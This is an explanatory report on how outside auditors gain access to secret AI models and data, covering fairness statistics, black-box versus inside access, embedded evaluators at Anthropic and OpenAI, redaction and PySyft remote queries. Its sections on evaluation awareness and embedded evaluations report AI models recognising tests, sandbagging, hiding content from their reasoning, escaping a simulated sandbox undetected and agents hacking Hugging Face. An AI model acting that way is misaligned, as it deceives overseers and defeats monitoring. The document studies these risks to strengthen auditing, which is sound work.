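| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the original interval |
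|---|---|
| Noisy totals from all the audit records (ε = 0.5) | 100% |
| 30% of the records | 64–72% |
| 3% of the records | 18–24% |
| All records, but without the model's least important input | 12–93% |
| All records, but with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% |
| Artificial records | 7% or less |

This is a strict measure, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found that serious misreadings are highly unlikely given a reasonable number of complete records.

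Artificial records did badly even by a more generous standard. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that learn the patterns in a real dataset and generate new records with similar patterns. Whenever the real data showed a gap between groups, the artificial data understated it. One program, PrivBayes, always produced data in which the groups appeared equal, whether or not they were. If a lender sent an auditor artificial applicant records in good faith, both could therefore miss the lender's discrimination.

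Small samples also made the wrong group appear disadvantaged. When the true gap was 7 points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people. The standard error formula would predict only about 1% for a single fixed model. The simulation's rate was probably higher partly because it also retrained the model and resampled the records each time. An auditor examining one fixed model should therefore make this mistake less often than the simulation suggests, but should still report an interval and not just a single figure.

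The test gave the best results when the auditor had the least access, receiving only a confusion matrix for each group, a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. Zaccour and colleagues protected the counts with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figures barely depend on any one person. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise. An ε of about 0.5 was enough for a reliable result with 1,000 people, and 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

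In the lender's case, an ε of 0.5 would typically change each approval total by about three people. That adds an error of about 0.008 to the gap, which is small compared with the sampling error of 0.031. With an ε of 0.05, the added error would be about 0.08, enough to obscure the result.

Totals can also serve as legal evidence. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only tables of past decisions and could not see the underlying records or query the model. Its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

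The drawback of published totals is that somebody has to decide in advance which groups and counts to compare, and an auditor who notices something odd can't go back to the records. For this reason, Zaccour and colleagues want published totals to complement access to individual records, not replace it. The totals are also only as reliable as the organisation that adds them up, which matters less when the auditor trusts the developer's honesty.

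Auditors who have records but no access to the model can train a copy, if they know the model's type and settings, and measure the gap in the copy. For the parole data, they would have needed about 160% more records to bring 90% of the estimates inside the original interval. If the developer is willing to run the real model for them, they need neither the copy nor the extra records.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher argue in a plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) that people should take a worrying disparity seriously even when the data is imperfect, because incomplete data tends to hide disparities. But in their results, the audit exaggerated the disparity when a model treated the groups equally and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group. A lender accused on the basis of incomplete records would therefore be right to ask which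 values were missing and for whom.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, where the auditor can only query the model, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/*n* of inputs of that kind. After 3,000 passed tests, that limit is one failure in 1,000, so a chatbot with a million conversations a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that users' inputs resemble the test inputs, but someone who wants to misuse the chatbot will look for inputs that the test left out.

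They add that black-box tests don't show which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, and a filter may be easy to remove. The tests are also little help in fixing a fault. A developer can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but the underlying problem may remain.

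Supporters of black-box audits point out that they need none of the developer's secrets and examine the system people actually use. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed said that inside access "can actually be a trap" because an auditor sees only part of what goes on inside, and that outputs matter because they affect people's lives. For example, an auditor who had only the weights of Claude Fable 5 would not have seen the product switch to an older model. Google went further in 2021 when it lobbied over the EU's AI Act. It wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

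The journalist worries mainly about companies that choose what to show, which matters less when the developer is honest. The argument for testing the real product still holds, but it supports adding black-box tests to an inside audit rather than replacing the audit with them. The claim that black-box testing requires no secrets to be shared is only half true, because an auditor who uses the developer's interface has to reveal the test questions.

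Casper and colleagues' evidence that gradients produce stronger attacks is clearest for image models, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly. Text is harder to adjust in small steps, and they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They make a stronger case for access that lets auditors fine-tune a model and inspect its internals, because auditors cannot learn from any number of ordinary questions what a model would do after further training.

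Much of the disagreement goes away once the auditor states the claim being tested. An auditor can check whether a model approves two groups at similar rates from its outputs, or even from totals, because the claim is about averages. Outputs alone can disprove the claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, but they can't prove it, because the claim covers every possible input and modification. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to publish the access they had along with their results, so that readers can tell which kind of claim the audit supports.

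### Models that recognise a test

Every black-box audit relies on the model behaving the same way during the test as it does in use. The lender's credit model does, because it applies the same arithmetic to every record. But this is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable language models, which often recognise when they are being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result.

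The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

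Until recently, auditors could often rely on the reasoning a model writes out while it works towards an answer. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that researchers learned much of what they know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, by reading this reasoning. AISI found that models now depend on it less. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

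AISI also tested a monitor that had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour and used a version without safeguards, the figure measures how easily escapes could go undetected, not how often they would occur.

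However, recognising a test doesn't always change a model's results or make the model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

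This gives auditors another reason to keep their methods secret, since the model itself may act on them. Secrecy can't solve the whole problem, because a model can guess at a test's purpose from the questions. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models that most often guessed wrong showed the largest gaps between tests and real use.

White-box access can help auditors detect a model's awareness that it is being tested, even when that awareness doesn't appear in its output. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internals to review transcripts of its own audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's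 behaviour, so readers can't correct the audit's results. An auditor with the same tools could try to suppress the internal signal and run the test again. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes evaluation awareness a central reason for giving evaluators more than black-box access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the most direct check, but it requires records of what customers asked the model to do. OpenAI could make the comparison because it holds those records, which an outside auditor usually can't get. The developer could instead run the auditor's scoring rule on the records and return only the success rates, just as the lender can return two totals without sharing its applicants' records.

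## Letting auditors inside under confidentiality agreements

The most direct way to audit a secret model is to let a few named people see the secrets after they promise not to disclose them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already give this kind of access to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists who test their computer security. The method needs no new technology, and an auditor who notices something odd can investigate it. But the auditors still know the secrets after the audit ends, so this method relies on trust more than any other.

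### Testing from outside, with a promise not to log

In a lighter arrangement, the auditor stays outside and sends its questions to the developer's interface, and the developer promises not to keep them. ARC Prize asks every developer it tests for this promise. Outsiders can also test unreleased models through an interface. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets outside teams use their own methods. Before GPT-5 was released, such teams tested it for deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other things.

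A developer can sincerely promise not to log an auditor's questions and still keep copies without knowing it. Encryption protects a question on its way to the developer, but the developer's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Copies can then end up in the request records that engineers use to trace faults, in a filter that looks for misuse, in a temporary store that speeds up repeated requests, or in a backup of any of these. To keep the promise, someone has to switch off or empty every one of them.

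The auditor can't tell from the answers whether a copy remains. It could put a unique nonsense phrase in its questions and later check whether a new model can complete the phrase. If the model can, the questions have probably leaked into its training data. If it can't, the auditor has learned little, because the questions may be sitting in a log that nobody has trained on yet, or the model may have seen the phrase without memorising it. Inspecting the developer's logging settings would give better evidence, but the auditor would have to go inside to do it. (Sealed hardware can replace the promise with a technical barrier.)

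Even if the lender keeps its promise to log none of the auditor's 1,000 records, it receives and processes them, so the auditor still needs a legal basis for sending them. The auditor also can't tell from the promise which version of the model produced the results.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, when some of the worst risks may already have arisen. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, during which it could start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, which an outsider can't see through an interface, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to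 an alarm.

Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees, along with evidence from training and internal use.

### Vetting, promises and the developer's machines

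Developers usually screen auditors before giving them inside access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person the nonprofit research lab sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This protects OpenAI's secrets but also gives the company a say in who examines it. An honest developer wouldn't reject an auditor for being critical, but its staff may be more comfortable with people they already know. The agreement would reduce this risk if it listed the permitted grounds for refusal and let the auditor report refusals.

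The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, which normally defines what is confidential, who may see it, what they may use it for, how long they must keep it confidential, and what they must return or delete afterwards. The agreement usually exempts information that is already public and disclosures that a court orders.

A confidentiality agreement can't stop an auditor from remembering a training method after moving to a rival company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

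The auditor also needs rules for its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has worked with several competing developers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on a project know about an unreleased model, what it can do, when it will be tested and which company built it. They refer to the model by a codename. These rules mainly guard against careless conversation, but they also limit what any one disloyal employee could reveal.

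An organisation with good rules can still have insecure computers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

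Developers therefore often prefer auditors to work on the developer's own machines, which gives the auditors de facto white-box access. The weights and training records stay where they were, so a later break-in at the auditor's office would expose only notes.

Working on the developer's machines protects the auditor's secrets much less than the developer's. Suppose the auditor takes its 1,000 records to the lender's office on an encrypted drive. The auditor must decrypt them on the lender's computer before the model can process them. Whoever administers that computer could then read them, so the auditor is again relying on a promise. For a small credit model, the two sides could use a computer with no network connection and wipe it together afterwards. This is much harder with a leading language model, which needs racks of specialised chips that usually belong to the developer or its cloud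 provider.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

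Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, six people from METR, on 15 October. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic requires evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company.

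Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

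Other evaluators are in a lower tier, with less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators it was already working with, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. A developer that trusts several auditors may still reasonably give only some of them full access, because each additional person with full access could leak information.

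Earlier reviews of Anthropic by METR were more limited. In METR's review of the company's 2025 report on sabotage risks, the private evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the October announcement, still followed older terms. It relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

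### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies had also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models.

OpenAI gives each assessor what it considers necessary for a particular task. This can include saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

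Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under human control. The team will test four claims: that training doesn't reward this behaviour, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

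Transluce's first project is shorter and narrower. From early December, its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. They can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released, read models' raw reasoning, examine many transcripts from earlier training and testing runs, and run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A more complete assessment is due in early 2027.

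METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, including its descriptions of this task and Goodfire's.

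| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert human control | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
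| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and documents | Transluce edits its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |
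| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest because METR can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's assessors mostly test stated claims, so it is easier to work out what confidential information each assessor needs.

### What employees may tell an auditor

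Conversations are harder to control than documents, which have clear owners and can carry a confidentiality label. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Under Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

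This rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken or may be describing a test system, and because a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But an unconfirmed remark may be the only sign of a problem, and if OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may be able to publish only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee outside the list therefore can't raise a concern through Apollo without the company's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

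A developer may want these limits simply to prevent accidental disclosures, since employees may not know which secrets an assessor is allowed to hear. It could keep that protection and still let assessors hear safety concerns from anyone in private, by applying the confirmation rule only to publication.

### What happens when a developer uses its right to redact

Redaction terms differ in how much the public can learn about the redaction itself. The strictest let the developer veto publication, so readers may never know that a report existed. Other terms require the developer to approve each non-public fact before publication. METR followed this procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote private reports for the participating companies, then a public report containing only what they had cleared. More open terms let the developer remove facts but allow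 the auditor to say that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

METR had this last kind of agreement with Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

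This left readers with a judgement they could not check. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

But the audit still corrected the public record. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal without yet doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company said it might plausibly have exceeded two overall, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested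 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers could easily have taken Anthropic's public statement, though not false, to mean that the company was further below two than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view no outsider could have reached from the public version of the risk report alone.

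Redaction matters less when the evidence is not commercially valuable. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Transcripts of a failed safeguard may be embarrassing, but a rival can't use them to train a better model. In the lender's case, the approval gap reveals little about the credit model, so an auditor could probably publish the whole result.

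Letting someone besides the auditor see the full report can partly make up for redactions. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not settled. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to boards and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Full reports help the developer's leadership act on the findings, but a sceptical outsider must then trust the committee as well as the auditor.

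Publication delays are easier to defend because they give a developer time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it, and to correct factual mistakes. An open-ended delay would work like a veto, so a careful agreement sets a deadline.

### How much assurance an inside audit gives

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit, based on the evidence behind it:

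| Level | Evidence and access | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
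| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would materially change the result | Not yet feasible |

The access they have in mind includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the level. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive items, on the developer's premises and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive for any auditor to read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

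By these standards, METR's work at Anthropic looks close to level 2, since it draws on private information from across the company. Transluce's six-week project looks more like level 1, because it examines one set of tests and OpenAI decides on any further access. Apollo has called for employee-equivalent access, which would be at least level 2, but the access it received at OpenAI is narrower. None of these audits could rule out a determined deception.

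Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November, almost four months later. An auditor who stays inside can notice such changes sooner than one who visits once a year.

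### Is limited access enough?

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

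OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for important safety claims. The company also said that there were no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right about the pledge, but whether the access is enough depends on the audit. If Transluce wants to know whether a test detects deception, it needs the test, the model and the transcripts, and private messages between engineers would add little. Limited access works badly for finding problems nobody has thought of, because even an honest developer can only offer evidence it knows to be relevant. Transluce has the right to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, although Transluce can't request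 a document it doesn't know exists.

### Independence, money and a shortage of auditors

An auditor that depends on the developer for money has a reason to be lenient. METR relies on donations and, according to its donation page, can't accept gifts from employees of leading AI companies or gifts made at their direction. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that METR took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. METR acknowledges that developers have given it access to models and free usage, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

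An auditor that refuses payment can still have other ties to the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to financial auditors.

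METR's disclosure of these ties counts in its favour, as does the disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold that it published a few weeks after starting work inside the company. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. This matters little while the developer remains willing, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants assurance that the audit will continue after a bad result.

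The shortage of suitable auditors makes this harder. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with each other, so a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to the other. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an official body to oversee auditors, and they warn that the field must grow quickly without becoming a box-ticking exercise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

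More auditors wouldn't help if they had no agreed way to judge the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. This objection is strong for questions such as how much AI speeds up research, which METR's experts were themselves unsure about, but weak in the lender's case, because anyone can check the formula for the approval gap.

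Inside audits also take a lot of skilled labour. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and a two-person team spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. If Apollo's team of six works full-time for four months, that will be 24 person-months of work. METR could take on more such projects after raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but few other auditors can expect donations on that scale.

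The lender's audit would be far cheaper. Two auditors could run 1,000 records through a small credit model and check the result in a day, and most of the effort would go into the contract and the background checks. The lender's main worry is that somebody might copy the model, which it could easily guard against by using its own computer in a supervised room. But the applicants' records would still have to pass through a machine that the lender controls, which is the auditor's main worry.

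## Remote queries, and what their answers reveal

If the developer already has the records an audit needs, the auditor can run the audit without visiting or bringing any records. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are the lender's own customers, and the lender knows which group each one belongs to. The auditor can send the lender a short program that counts the approvals in each group, and get two totals back. In a remote query like this, the auditor sends code to run on the developer's data or model and receives only an approved answer.

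Government statisticians have long done something similar by hand. OpenMined describes the US system of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and develop their analysis on a secure computer. After they go home, an employee reviews the code, runs it and sends them the output. Remote query software spares researchers the trip. It also lets auditors ask new questions without waiting for the developer's engineers to build an interface for each one.

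### From a fake copy to a real answer

PySyft is OpenMined's free, open-source library for remote queries, written for the programming language Python. With PySyft, the lender's audit would go like this:

1. The lender starts a PySyft server on its own computers and loads the real log of loan decisions, together with a mock copy. The mock copy has the same columns, data types and number of rows, but the values are made up.
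2. The lender gives the auditor an account, which lets the auditor download the mock copy but not the real log.
3. The auditor writes a program that counts approvals by group, and runs it on the mock copy to find mistakes. The result at this stage means nothing.
4. The auditor submits the program, with an explanation of its purpose, as a request to run it on the real log.
5. The lender reads the program, tries it on the mock copy, and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes.
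6. The approved program runs on the real log, on the lender's server.
7. The auditor downloads the answer, which is 310 approvals in group A and 260 in group B.

In OpenMined's tutorial, the developer runs the program and sees the result before releasing it, so a dishonest developer could withhold an unfavorable result. The developer could also load a misleadingly favorable log. OpenMined acknowledges that in this simplest version the auditor has to trust that nobody has faked or swapped the data.

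Honest developers also make mistakes. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) mentions that Facebook accidentally gave outside researchers faulty data, which undermined the academic work based on it. The lender's auditor can reduce this risk by having its program also report the number of rows, the first and last dates, and how many values are missing. The auditor could then see, for example, that the log stops in March.

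### Structured transparency

PySyft is based on structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines this as enforcing rules set in advance about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

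They describe two obstacles to doing this with ordinary records. The "copy problem" is that anyone who receives a copy of some information can use it as they like, regardless of what they promised. The "bundling problem" is that one fact often comes attached to others. A driver's licence, for instance, proves its owner's age but also shows an address. A remote query deals with both problems, because the auditor gets no copy of the log and sees the two totals without the 1,000 records behind them.

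Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the lender's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The auditor's program uses records that the auditor can't read |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to the inputs | The totals don't reveal any one customer's decision |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | The auditor can confirm that the log is the real one |
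| Output verification | The recipient can check the calculation | The auditor can confirm that the lender ran the approved program |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the agreed use won't change | Neither side can alter the approved program alone |

The simplest PySyft setup gives the lender input privacy and a veto over every use of its data. It provides neither kind of verification, and it protects output privacy only if someone adds a safeguard to the answers. Trask and colleagues think verification is probably unnecessary when nobody has a reason to tamper with the data or the calculation. A lender and an auditor who trust each other's honesty are in that situation.

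### The Christchurch Call trials

The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies, formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Its aim is to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards such content, but the platforms' data was private. In 2022, New Zealand, the US, Microsoft and Twitter announced a partnership to develop OpenMined's tools for this purpose. According to a UK government case study, *OpenMined*, the first phase ended in November 2023, after four outside researchers had used PySyft to query data at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion.

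*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes both audits. LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, a project that builds privacy software, each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session. The researchers asked how activity differed between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected job adverts. LinkedIn required them to add random noise to every answer and limited how much each query could reveal. Dailymotion provided 10 million records of video recommendations and, instead of requiring noise, had its staff review every query by hand.

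At Dailymotion, the researchers used the company's internal "suggestiveness score", which combines signs of violence and sexual content, to compare algorithms. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Under the main algorithm, the top 10% of videos received 75% of all recommendations. The equivalent figure at LinkedIn was 25% for its AI-based ranking and 23% for its traditional one.

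The other LinkedIn result is harder to interpret. Industries such as technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that their method can uncover algorithmic bias, but it may only show that office workers use LinkedIn more than builders do. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed the posts that the algorithm could have shown but didn't. An auditor can write any program for a remote query, but the developer decides what data to load, and LinkedIn's data contained only top-ranked posts.

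The trials saved legal work. Beers and Toner say that the Dailymotion project needed no extensive legal review, because the researchers never saw the data. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that not seeing the data spared the researchers from legal liability.

Writing the queries took longer than one would expect from the seven steps. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data. Its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real values had long tails and many outliers, which caused unforeseen problems. The researchers had to send repeated requests to learn what the real data looked like. At Dailymotion, someone also had to read each request, which added to the delay. More realistic mock data would have helped, but it would also have revealed more about the real data.

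The project also depended on willing companies. Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that Meta, Google and TikTok had not joined. Beers and Toner note that participating companies could refuse any question, and they want laws compelling developers to cooperate with important research.

### Searching a training set that the auditor can't read

Auditors can also use remote queries to examine data from before a model existed. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to test whether an outsider could search a private training set for dangerous biological knowledge. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Some of the documents came from a non-public collection, supplied by the UK's AI Safety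 Institute, that contained a lot of information about these organisms.

The evaluator wrote a keyword search, tested it on mock data and submitted it through PySyft. The search ranked documents by how often a term appeared in them, and gave more weight to terms that were rare across the collection. In the results, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

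| Search term | Precision | Recall |
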